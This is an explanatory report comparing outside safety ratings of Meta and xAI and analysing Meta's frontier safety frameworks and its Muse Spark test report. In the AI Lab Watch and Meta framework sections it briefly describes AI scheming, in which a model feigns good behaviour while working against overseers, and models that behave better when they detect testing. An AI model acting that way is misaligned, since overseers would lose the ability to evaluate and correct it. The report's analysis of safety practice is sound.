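# Why Meta and xAI Score Low in Outside Assessments of Frontier AI Safety

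## How outside groups rate AI companies on safety

Published AI safety ratings assess how the companies that build the most capable AI models manage their models' risks. They focus mostly on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or an AI system beyond human control. Nonprofits and individual researchers produce the ratings, largely from public documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, rates companies' written safety policies. One analyst, Zach Stein-Perlman, ran a third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, until September 2025. The three use different evidence, so a company can score acceptably in one and badly in another.

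Meta is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It became known in AI for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download, but it keeps Muse Spark, the model from its current flagship line that the 2026 Index assessed, on its own servers.

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it in February 2026 and it now trades as SpaceXAI, though the raters still use the old name. It is no straggler whose safety work could be ignored because its models are weak. In August 2026 SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) reported a score level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a composite of nine capability benchmarks, and a larger model followed in September.

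### The terms

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to write such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of the texts, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Meta and xAI. A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

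Most frameworks are based on thresholds, which are test results or capability levels at which the company must strengthen its protections or halt. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, if it can meaningfully help people with only basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model without adequate safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, to stop it from giving harmful help. Meta ties its thresholds to how far a model would enable particular threat scenarios, and xAI relies on numerical benchmark results.

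To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause severe harm. One of OpenAI's evaluations asks three troubleshooting questions about each of 52 expert-written laboratory protocols. The model's score is compared with those of twelve people with PhDs, whose 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. Such tests are easy to do badly, because a model that refuses the questions will score low whatever it knows. Careful testers therefore also run a version without the refusal training and give it tools and time to work. This is called elicitation, and without it a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

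The results appear in a model card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and limits. Some developers call it a system card.

When a company releases a model with open weights, anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. Users can then train it to stop refusing requests and run it without the developer's filters. Meta has released Llama 4 this way and xAI has released Grok 1, but both are older models, and neither company has released the weights of the flagship models that the 2026 Index examined.

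The last term, operational adequacy, means whether a developer's staff, procedures, decision rights and security are good enough for the risks of what it builds. A document alone cannot establish this, because a company could publish an excellent framework and employ nobody with the authority to apply it.

### Promises, practice, behaviour and harm

A rating can measure a company's commitments, its disclosed practices, its model's behaviour, or the harm people do with the model. Much of the argument about low scores comes from confusing these. For biological weapons, the commitment might be a promise in the company's framework to hold back a model that crosses a threshold. The disclosed practice might be a statement in a model card that the company ran the relevant tests. Outsiders can measure behaviour by asking the finished model hazardous virology questions and counting how many it refuses.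 The harm would be someone using the model to hurt people.

Publishing a safety framework doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. A company that publishes almost nothing, on the other hand, might still have a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests.

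SaferAI measures only promises, while AI Lab Watch looked mainly at disclosed practice. The Index covers all four and combines them into one grade, so it is the broadest of the three ratings and the hardest to interpret.

### How the Index arrives at a grade

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Each indicator is a topic on which the Institute's staff collect facts about every company. Thirty-five come from the previous edition, and the two new ones cover major safety incidents and military use. The last column below is an interpretation, not the Institute's labelling.

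| Domain | Indicators | Examples of the evidence | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations, outside testing before release | Disclosed practice |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarking, incidents, military use | Behaviour and harm |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk | Promises |
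| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling far more capable AI, safety research | Promises and disclosed practice |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing rules and track record | Promises and disclosed practice |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Incident reporting, positions on safety laws | Disclosed practice and public statements |

The staff work from model cards, research papers, policy documents, benchmark results and press reports, and they stopped collecting evidence for this edition on 3 June 2026. To fill gaps in the public record, they also send each company a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Five of the nine companies answered, including Meta. xAI did not answer, for the first time since the Index began. Not answering hurts a company in two ways, because the panel has less evidence to go on and because answering the survey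 is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators.

The evidence then goes to a panel of seven outside experts, made up of machine-learning professors and governance specialists. Each expert grades the domains that fit their expertise, so a domain grade may rest on fewer than seven opinions. They grade every company from A to F, with pluses and minuses, against a fixed written scale, so every company could fail. In Risk Assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review, a C means partial assessments with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment.

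The Institute does not set weights within a domain, so one panellist may give the most weight to independent testing and another to elicitation. The Institute presents this as a way to use expert judgment, but concedes that it is in tension with consistency between panellists. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a D was unanimous or the average of a C and an F.

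The Institute converts each panellist's letter grade to a number, from 4.0 for an A and 3.0 for a B down to 0 for an F, with a plus or minus moving it by about a third of a point. It averages the panellists' numbers within each domain, then averages the six domains. If three panellists give an imaginary company B- (2.7), C (2.0) and D+ (1.3) for Risk Assessment, its score in that domain is 2.0. If its other five domains score 1.0, 2.3, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.7, its overall score is 1.5. The published letters are consistent with rounding down, so the number is more informative than the letter when a score is near a boundary. Under that rule, 1.5 would earn a D+ because a C- requires 1.7.

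The second average weights all six domains equally, regardless of how many indicators each has. The four indicators on safety frameworks together count as much as the ten on information sharing. A company with a poor record of actual harm can lose at most a sixth of the available marks through the Current Harms domain.

### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

Stelling and colleagues, writing for SaferAI, graded all twelve published AI safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Earlier work such as *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* had proposed criteria for grading these policies but had not applied them. The SaferAI team took its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Each company gets a score between 0% (no mention) and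 100% (exemplary) on each criterion. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions, a second did it for governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can dispute particular judgments, which they can't do with the Index's confidential grading.

The criteria have nested weights. In the July 2025 version, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reproduces, risk analysis made up 25% of the total score. Setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, made up 35% of the risk analysis score. Defining that tolerance made up 80% of the risk tolerance score, split evenly among three criteria. Each of the three, such as stating the tolerance at least in words, was therefore worth about 2.3% of the total. By the same calculation,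 having a protocol for go/no-go decisions was worth about 1.6%, based on the weights in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). That seems low for the rule that decides whether a dangerous model is released, although with so many criteria, no single one can count for much.

This method scores "we may consider" pausing lower than "we will" pause, on the reasoning that outsiders can hold a company only to a firm commitment. Good model cards earn no credit, although SaferAI counted them in its first ratings, in 2024. SaferAI dropped them because a model card records what a company did once, whereas a framework commits the company for the future, and because large companies publish more.

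Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they can check whether a framework describes a process but cannot assess whether the process is any good. A company could earn marks for setting a threshold even if it were so high that no dangerous model would ever reach it. The benchmark is also deliberately aspirational, so a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 54%.

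For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman listed actions he thought AI companies should take and used public information to score them on whether they did. In July 2025 AI Lab Watch (2025) had seven categories. Risk assessment carried 27% of the weight, and preventing "scheming", in which an AI system feigns good behaviour while working against its overseers, carried 21%. Support for safety research carried 14%, preventing misuse 12%, security against the most capable attackers 12%, sharing information about risks 8%, and planning 6%. Much of the score therefore depended on preparation for models more dangerous than those that existed at the time, and no category counted harm that a company's products had already done.

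The site described its scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and to seeing the site mostly as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, the reply was that they were much better than nothing and better than any available substitute. That is a fair defence of the scores as a rough guide, but it doesn't justify reading much into a gap of two or three points.

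The three ratings are not independent. The Index takes its Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied underlying evidence, and the Index's review of safety research builds on AI Lab Watch's tracking. The Index panel does its own grading, but if SaferAI's list of what a framework should contain is biased, some of that bias carries over to the Index.

### Limits of the Index

The most serious weakness the Institute identifies in its own method is that companies decide what to publish, so the panel often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. If one developer never tests whether its model can speed up AI research, and another tests this thoroughly but doesn't publish the results, the panel has no basis for grading them differently on this point.

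A company may get a low grade because it hasn't published its safety practices, so how much weight the grade deserves depends on what the reader wants to judge. Stelling and colleagues, who face the same problem, argue that companies ought to document these practices publicly and that a gap in the documents is therefore itself a failing. This seems right for accountability, since a regulator or customer cannot rely on safety work that nobody outside the company can inspect. But a missing document is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous.

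The grade can also be too high. The Institute cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful, so a developer with good documents and poor practices may outscore one whose practices are better than its documents. The grade also barely reflects some of the most important matters, including weight security and safety culture, which bear directly on operational adequacy. Companies rarely disclose how they protect model weights from theft, so the Institute looks instead at how they assess their models' hacking abilities. It also says that its focus on documented practice may undervalue safety culture.

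Four of the nine indicators in the Current Harms domain are suites of benchmarks, and the sheets list no results from any of them for Meta's Muse Spark. The panel therefore graded Meta in this domain on the other five indicators. One of the suites gives a model 5,694 prompts and counts how often it refuses appropriately. The Institute treats good results on the benchmarks as a minimum, because such tests miss harms like self-harm after long conversations with a chatbot.

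It is unclear which xAI model the grade describes. The panel read about dangerous-capability evaluations of Grok 4.1 and benchmark results for Grok 4.3, and xAI has since replaced both models. The newest, Grok 4.7, came out more than three months after the Institute stopped collecting evidence. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes it as having a larger base model and the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date".

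## What the ratings say and where the two companies lose points

Meta came last in the first edition of the Index, in December 2024, with an overall score of 0.65 on the scale where an A is 4.0. xAI came second to last with 0.75. Neither company has finished last overall in later editions.

| Edition | Companies graded | Meta | xAI | Anthropic (first each time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 0.65 (F), 6th | 0.75 (D-), 5th | 2.13 (C) |
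| Summer 2025 | 7 | 1.06 (D), 5th | 1.23 (D), 4th | 2.64 (C+) |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 1.10 (D), 6th | 1.17 (D), 4th | 2.67 (C+) |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 1.32 (D+), 4th | 0.65 (F), 7th | 2.66 (C+) |

A company's rank depends a good deal on which others are included. Each edition after the first added one company, and the newcomer finished last each time: DeepSeek in Summer 2025, Alibaba Cloud in Winter 2025 and Mistral in Summer 2026. Among the five American developers in the Index (counting Google DeepMind as American, since Google owns it), Meta and xAI have taken the bottom two places in all four editions. Meta was the lowest of the five until July 2026, when it rose from sixth to fourth overall and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. xAI received one of the three failing grades in that edition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the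 three went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe.

In Winter 2025, the companies ranked fourth to eighth were all within 0.19 points of each other, and xAI led Meta by 0.07, so the ranks make the result look more decisive than it was. The Summer 2026 gap is much harder to dismiss. Meta led xAI by 0.67 points, which put it about halfway between xAI and Google DeepMind, which came third with 2.01.

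Comparing scores across editions is risky because the Future of Life Institute has changed both the indicators and the panel. The Summer 2025 edition had 33 indicators, four fewer than the latest. Meta gained 0.41 between the first two editions, but Anthropic gained 0.51, so some of Meta's early improvement may come from the revised method. Anthropic's score has hardly moved since Summer 2025, so later changes in Meta's and xAI's scores are easier to attribute to the companies, or at least to what the panel could see of them.

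### Ratings outside the Index

Two groups of researchers rated Meta in autumn 2023 and reached opposite results. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023), written for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, compared six companies' safety policies with 42 practices that the British government had just recommended. Fifteen researchers gave each policy two points for a practice it met, one for a practice it might meet, and none for a practice it failed to meet. Meta got 48% of the available points, the lowest score of the six. Amazon was second lowest with 58%, Google DeepMind had 75%, and Anthropic led with 82%. The review did not cover xAI, which was only a few months old.

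In October 2023, Meta ranked first of ten companies in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, how the models work and how people use them. Meta's Llama 2 scored 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

Meta's open-weight releases probably explain much of this contrast. Most of the points Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues deducted from Meta were for its practices on securing model weights and preventing misuse, and a company that gives its weights away will struggle with both. But open-weight developers tend to do well on transparency. Readers can't learn much from either result about how carefully Meta tested Llama 2 for dangerous capabilities.

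Meta lost its lead on transparency when its score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in December 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) placed it last of the six companies that the project had scored every year. Part of the drop comes from changes to the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes new indicators and a higher bar for several old ones, and the average score fell by 17 points. But Meta lost 29 points, and of the seven companies whose scores fell, only Meta, OpenAI and Mistral lost ten or more. Stanford HAI also points to Meta's failure to publish a technical report for Llama 4.

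xAI entered the transparency ranking in 2025 and tied with Midjourney, which makes an image generator, for the lowest score, 14. Stanford HAI says that the two companies share no information about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks. For xAI's risks this seems too harsh, or out of date. The Index panel, working from evidence up to November 2025, found that xAI had begun to share more about its risk assessments. Timing may explain part of the difference, since *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the ranking, dates the initial scoring to July and August. xAI also didn't prepare a report on itself for the Stanford team, which had to collect the information on its own. Anthropic didn't prepare one either, though, and it came second among the six companies with scores for every year.

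AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and xAI 3% in July 2025, compared with 27% for Anthropic and 21% for Google DeepMind. Most of each company's score came from one category. Meta scored 28% for supporting safety research, which has a weight of 14% and so contributed 3.9 of its 5 points. xAI scored 28% for sharing information about risks, which has a weight of 8% and so contributed 2.2 of its 3 points. Both scored 1% on risk assessment, the most heavily weighted category, and zero on preventing misuse and on security. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends almost entirely on the weights Stein-Perlman gave to safety research and information sharing, but both are far behind the three leaders regardless of those weights.

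SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, put xAI at the bottom, as Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (2024). xAI has since published a framework and moved up. In the December 2025 ratings by Stelling and colleagues, it scored 16%, the same as Nvidia and ahead of three other companies. Meta scored 21%, above the median of 18%.

| Rating | Date | Companies rated | Meta | xAI | Highest score |
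|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre review | Autumn 2023 | 6 | 48% (last) | Not rated | Anthropic, 82% |
| Transparency Index | October 2023 | 10 | 54 (first) | Not rated | Meta, 54 |
| AI Lab Watch | July 2025 | 7 | 5% (4th) | 3% (joint 5th) | Anthropic, 27% |
| SaferAI | December 2025 | 12 | 21% (4th) | 16% (joint 8th) | Anthropic, 34% |
| Transparency Index | December 2025 | 13 | 31 | 14 (joint last) | IBM, 95 |

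SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and Meta and xAI have both revised their frameworks, so the December 2025 percentages describe older documents.

### Why Meta beats Google DeepMind on SaferAI's scale

SaferAI rated Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, which scored 20%. Google DeepMind scored far higher than Meta in the other 2025 ratings that cover both companies' safety practices, with 21% to Meta's 5% on AI Lab Watch and 2.08 to 1.10 in the Winter 2025 Index.

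Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments. Their rating doesn't count Google DeepMind's safety research and model cards, which help the company in the other ratings. Meta's framework commits the company more explicitly to modelling how its AI could cause a catastrophe, and gives more detail on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on wording that leaves the company free to decide later.

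Even in SaferAI's ratings, Meta's advantage over Google DeepMind is small and uneven. Meta scores higher on risk analysis (27% to 21%) and governance (15% to 12%), and the two are almost level on identifying risks. Google DeepMind scores higher on risk treatment (27% to 20%), which covers what a company will do to keep a dangerous model from causing harm.

The explanation works well for AI Lab Watch, where risk assessment and support for safety research account for about 11 of the 16 points between the two companies.

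This explanation is less satisfying for the Future of Life Institute's Index. In the Winter 2025 edition, the panel gave Google DeepMind 2.45 and Meta 1.62 in the Safety Frameworks domain, which uses SaferAI's indicators. So the panel and SaferAI disagreed about the frameworks themselves. The reviewers' comments suggest why. They praised Google DeepMind for covering manipulation and misaligned AI and for adding early-warning tests. They also liked Meta's threat modelling, but thought a model would have to become too dangerous before the framework required stronger protections.

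The panel could mark Meta down for setting its threshold too high, but SaferAI's method does not allow that. The panel's judgment is more useful for telling whether a framework would restrain a company, although SaferAI's is easier to check. By Summer 2026 the disagreement had shrunk, and the panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-.

xAI's result on the same scale is also odd. It matches Google DeepMind on identifying risks (22%) and analysing them (21%), and beats it on governance (16% to 12%). Its low overall score comes from risk treatment, where it got 5%, the worst of the twelve companies. xAI had described threats about as well as Google DeepMind, but had committed itself to very little in response.

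### Where the points went in Winter 2025

The table gives the two companies' grades by domain in the last two editions of the Index, with the numerical scores for Winter 2025.

| Domain | Meta, Winter 2025 | Meta, Summer 2026 | xAI, Winter 2025 | xAI, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D (1.18) | D+ | D (1.18) | D- |
| Current Harms | D+ (1.33) | D- | F (0.57) | F |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ (1.62) | C- | D+ (1.50) | D |
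| Existential Safety | F (0.33) | F | F (0.40) | F |
| Governance & Accountability | D (1.28) | D+ | D (1.20) | F |
| Information Sharing | D- (0.85) | D+ | C (2.20) | D |

Existential Safety has the worst grades, but it explains little of why these two companies trail the leader, Anthropic, which scored only 1.22 there in Winter 2025. Summed over the six domains, Anthropic was about 9.5 points ahead of Meta. Information Sharing accounted for 2.9 of those points and Risk Assessment for 2.0, together more than half of the gap. Safety Frameworks accounted for only 1.0.

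Meta's Information Sharing score was the lowest of all eight companies. The reviewers marked it down for its leaders' dismissals of existential risk and its lobbying against safety legislation, including California's SB 1047, the EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. In Risk Assessment, they complained that Meta's model card gave too little detail about its tests.

xAI was 9.0 points behind Anthropic, and its losses were more evenly spread. It lost 2.0 points in Risk Assessment, 1.9 in Current Harms, 1.6 in Governance & Accountability and 1.5 in Information Sharing. It had the worst Current Harms score of any company, and the reviewers singled out its very poor results on the refusal benchmark, AIR-Bench.

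xAI's small overall lead over Meta in that edition came almost entirely from Information Sharing. It also led by 0.07 in Existential Safety, but in the other four domains it was level with Meta or behind. The panel's reasons for the relatively good Information Sharing grade were that Elon Musk speaks openly about extreme risks and that xAI had released its chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the user's message. It released the prompt after two controversies in which someone had allegedly changed it without authorisation. So on testing, current harms and frameworks taken together, Meta was already ahead of xAI before the ranks changed.

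### What changed in July 2026

Meta's grade rose in four domains and fell in one. In Risk Assessment, the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition credited Meta with running more evaluations, internally and with outside testers, although it had not tested for manipulation. Meta also pays outsiders to report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Its Safety Frameworks grade rose because the new framework gives more detail on how Meta identifies and models threats. The reviewers still objected that the framework does not disclose its thresholds, gives the board no power over releases, and weakens earlier commitments to pause development.

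Meta's grade for Governance & Accountability rose only from D to D+. The panel credited Meta for its whistleblowing provisions but held that it undermines them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. Information Sharing rose the most, by two steps, which the panel attributed to a change in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle. A change in attitude is weaker evidence of improvement than the extra testing, and the same reviewers described Meta's disclosure record as weak and its stance on safety regulation as adversarial.

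Meta's grade fell in one domain, Current Harms, from D+ to D-. One reviewer cited its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding, and incidents with sexual companion chatbots. The panel saw this history under the new indicator for major safety incidents and had no benchmark results for Muse Spark to weigh against it. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies that publish no safety framework, both got a C- in this domain.

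Four of xAI's grades fell and none rose, and the Future of Life Institute's summary lists no progress for the company. Risk Assessment fell to D- because the reviewers found large gaps in xAI's tests, including no data on whether its models can do AI research, and weak efforts to draw out what the models could do. Safety Frameworks fell to D because the framework names nobody with the authority to decide and provides for no audit or oversight body. One reviewer concluded that its thresholds are in effect not binding.

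Current Harms stayed at F, but the criticism behind the grade became much more serious. In Winter 2025 the reviewers mainly discussed xAI's benchmark results. In Summer 2026 they cited reports that Grok had generated sexual images of children on a mass scale and that people had used it to undress people in photographs, including minors.

xAI's grades fell most in Information Sharing, from C to D, and Governance & Accountability, from D to F. Its overall score fell by 0.52, or about 3.1 points summed over the six domains. Based on the letter grades, these two domains account for between 1.4 and 2.4 of those points.

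On Information Sharing, the reviewers said that xAI is largely silent on policy apart from Musk's personal support for SB 1047, and that its actions don't match what Musk says. Much of this was already true in Winter 2025, when the panel counted Musk's warnings in xAI's favour. xAI also still publishes some of its system prompts. The grade may therefore have fallen as much because the reviewers interpreted xAI's behaviour less charitably as because the company did anything new.

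The Institute gives no specific reason for xAI's F in Governance & Accountability, but the most likely explanation is the missing survey. xAI has no public whistleblowing policy, but its Winter 2025 survey answers described who oversees reports from staff, how independent the investigations are, and how the company protects people from retaliation. Without a survey in 2026, the panel had none of this information. The missing survey cannot explain the whole decline, because xAI had already dropped from C- to D in this domain between the two 2025 editions, and it answered the survey for the second. Those two grades are not quite comparable, though, because the Institute moved its lobbying indicator out of the domain between the editions. Still, the F is weak evidence that xAI protects its staff any less than it did a year earlier.

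Meta did the opposite, skipping the Winter 2025 survey and answering the next one. In both editions, the five companies that answered took the top five places. A company with good practices to report has more reason to answer, so this does not prove that answering decides the ranking. The direct effect of answering on the score is also small. If a panellist weighted the ten Information Sharing indicators equally, going from an F to an A on the survey indicator would add 0.4 to the domain score and 0.07 to the overall score. The indirect effect, through the evidence the answers supply, is harder to estimate.

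The survey alone cannot explain Meta's present lead over xAI, because Meta also has better grades in Risk Assessment, Current Harms and Safety Frameworks. It also does not explain why xAI ranks below Z.ai, which is fifth with 0.88. xAI has higher grades than Z.ai in Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks, and the two have the same letter grades in Existential Safety, Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing. Z.ai has the higher grade only in Current Harms.

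## Judging Meta's safety framework and test reports

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025 to keep a promise it made at the AI Seoul Summit. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presented the framework as a way to guard against the most serious risks while keeping the benefits of open release. On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced it with a longer document under a new name. Some familiar criticisms of "Meta's framework" are about the first version and no longer apply to the current one, which the Summer 2026 panel graded.

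### The 2025 framework

Meta (2025) starts from six disastrous outcomes the company wants to prevent and works backwards. Three are cyber outcomes: a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, automated discovery and exploitation of serious unknown flaws in popular software, and widespread economic damage from automated scams. The other three involve chemical or biological weapons. In one, people with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact. In the other two, skilled groups make high-impact biological weapons, either copies of known agents or new ones.

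A risk must pass four tests to get on this list. Meta must be able to describe and simulate a path to the outcome, the outcome must be catastrophic, it must not already be possible with existing tools, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The list does not include an AI system escaping human control. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* called it strange to cover only misuse by people when experts expected AI agents to be a major trend that year.

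For each outcome, Meta writes threat scenarios, which describe how someone might use a model to cause that outcome. It then lists the capabilities the model would need and tests for them. If the model has them, Meta tests it more closely, possibly with an uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who have only existing resources. Meta then assigns the model to one of three levels. The table shows how the levels changed in 2026.

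| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and safeguards cannot remove the risk. Stop development. | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and safeguards cannot remove the risk. Develop only with safeguards. |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. |
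| Moderate (2026: "moderate or lower") | No significant uplift. Release. | No substantial contribution. Deploy. |

In the 2025 version, a model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely" enable the scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Center for AI Policy complained that it was unclear how to interpret the word. Suppose two companies' models could each guide an unskilled group through making a chemical weapon. Neither model would uniquely enable the scenario, because the group could use the other one. Neither would fit the definition of high risk either, which covers models that help significantly but do not enable the scenario. Meta would presumably have treated such a model as high risk, but the wording did not require that.

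Even a model that met the "uniquely" test might not have stayed at the critical level. Meta would have paused development and looked for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would have added them to the framework as new scenarios and tested again, and the model could have moved down to the high level. Looking for other barriers is reasonable, because someone who knows how to make a weapon may still be unable to build it, but the process allowed Meta to change the test after a model had failed it.

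Meta set no numerical thresholds because it believed the science of evaluation could not yet support them, and it left the final judgment of uplift to senior decision-makers. The glossary also defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced ones (the wording in the introduction was "match or exceed"), so the framework might not have applied at all to a model that trailed its competitors.

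Stelling and colleagues gave this version 23% for identifying risks, 27% for analysing them, 20% for treating them and 15% for governing the process. This fits the framework's text, since Meta scored highest on analysis, where it had a real method for deriving a test from an outcome, and lowest on governance, where it left release decisions to an unnamed "leadership team".

### The 2026 framework

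The most important improvement in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the switch from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. Several models can be material factors at once, so Meta can no longer discount the danger of its own model because a competitor's is equally dangerous.

Meta made a related change that is missing from its change log. The 2025 version left out any outcome that people could already bring about with existing tools, so every capable model a competitor released could have shortened Meta's list of risks. The new version measures risk against what people could do without general-purpose AI. The old baseline still applies in uplift studies, where the comparison group has access to existing AI models. A model that only matches its competitors may therefore show little uplift.

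The cyber scenarios became broader in one way and narrower in another. In 2025 the AI had to defeat a fully patched network with state-of-the-art security, a bar that *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described as very high. Now the target needs only the defences typical of its kind, but the attack must also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. That requirement may be part of what a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute meant by complaining that the framework narrows which risks are in scope.

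Meta also added loss of control as a third area of risk. It looks for two failures, losing the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor the model afterwards. A model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves better as a result would contribute to the first. The framework now applies to any model that is likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier ones in a risk area, or that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, even if it trails competitors' models.

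The panel's criticism of the pause commitment is fair but easy to overstate. Meta changed the instruction at the critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", but it also writes that it will continue development only once it has finished its risk assessments and has working safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta followed that sentence strictly, it would have to pause. But the summary table sets a looser condition, that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", and Meta doesn't define acceptable. The old commitment also had a loophole, based on new scenarios, but Meta has removed it.

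In both versions of its framework, Meta promises to protect a critical-level model's weights from theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". It attaches no such condition at the high level, so the promise is, oddly, weaker for the more dangerous model.

Meta now publishes specific thresholds for cyberattacks, so the complaint that it does not disclose its thresholds is half right. The first test is a set of simple "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a single target to find a hidden piece of text. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, with ten attempts at each exercise, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta treats it as high risk until harder testing is complete. One result that would confirm the high rating is the model completing an attack on a corporate-scale network without setting off any standard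 alarms.

For chemical and biological weapons, Meta gives no such figure for capability, only illustrative figures for the safeguards. On BioTIER, a set of prompts about dangerous biology, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under each of a set of typical jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals). A system could pass while giving unsafe answers to six in ten dangerous requests under one of these jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Meta's "strong threat modeling" but judged its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate, which is understandable given these figures.

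### One scenario from capability to decision

Meta first applied the new rules in public to Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, is detailed enough to trace a single scenario, in which small groups with low or moderate skill gain the scientific ability to carry out complex chemical or biological procedures.

Capabilities that would enable this include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, expertise in the relevant speciality, and the ability to explain technical material to a layperson. Muse Spark has these capabilities. It correctly answered 88.4% of the questions on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Experts scored about 60% on a subset of those questions. On a harder test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, which Meta describes as well above the expert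 baseline.

Legitimate researchers need the same knowledge, so Meta worked with Faculty, a consultancy, on 44 tasks closer to an actual attack. Each represents a bottleneck that would otherwise stop an attacker. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and Meta labelled a result "possibly enabling" if the model averaged at least 50% of the points and "likely enabling" if it averaged at least 70%. Meta tested a version of the model without most of its refusal training and used a jailbreak to overcome the remaining refusals. The model averaged at least 50% on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks about planning and carrying out an attack.

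Those scores could understate or overstate the model's ability. The model had no internet access or other tools, so it might do better when people use it with them. The experts had also listed "critical failures", but Meta left these out of the results because the experts disagreed about how to define them. Instructions that earn 70% of the points may therefore still contain a mistake that ruins the whole procedure.

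Meta concluded that it could not rule out a substantial contribution and rated the model high risk before safeguards. Neither the framework nor the report gives a number of tasks that would have required this conclusion, so Meta relied on judgment and chose a cautious rating.

The new wording may have changed the result here too. Meta ran the same tasks on an unnamed leading open-weight model, which reached the lower mark on 8 chemical, 9 biological and 12 operational tasks, so it was about as capable as Muse Spark. By the 2025 definition, Muse Spark could hardly have "uniquely" enabled anything. If Meta had measured uplift against existing AI models, it might even have rated the risk moderate.

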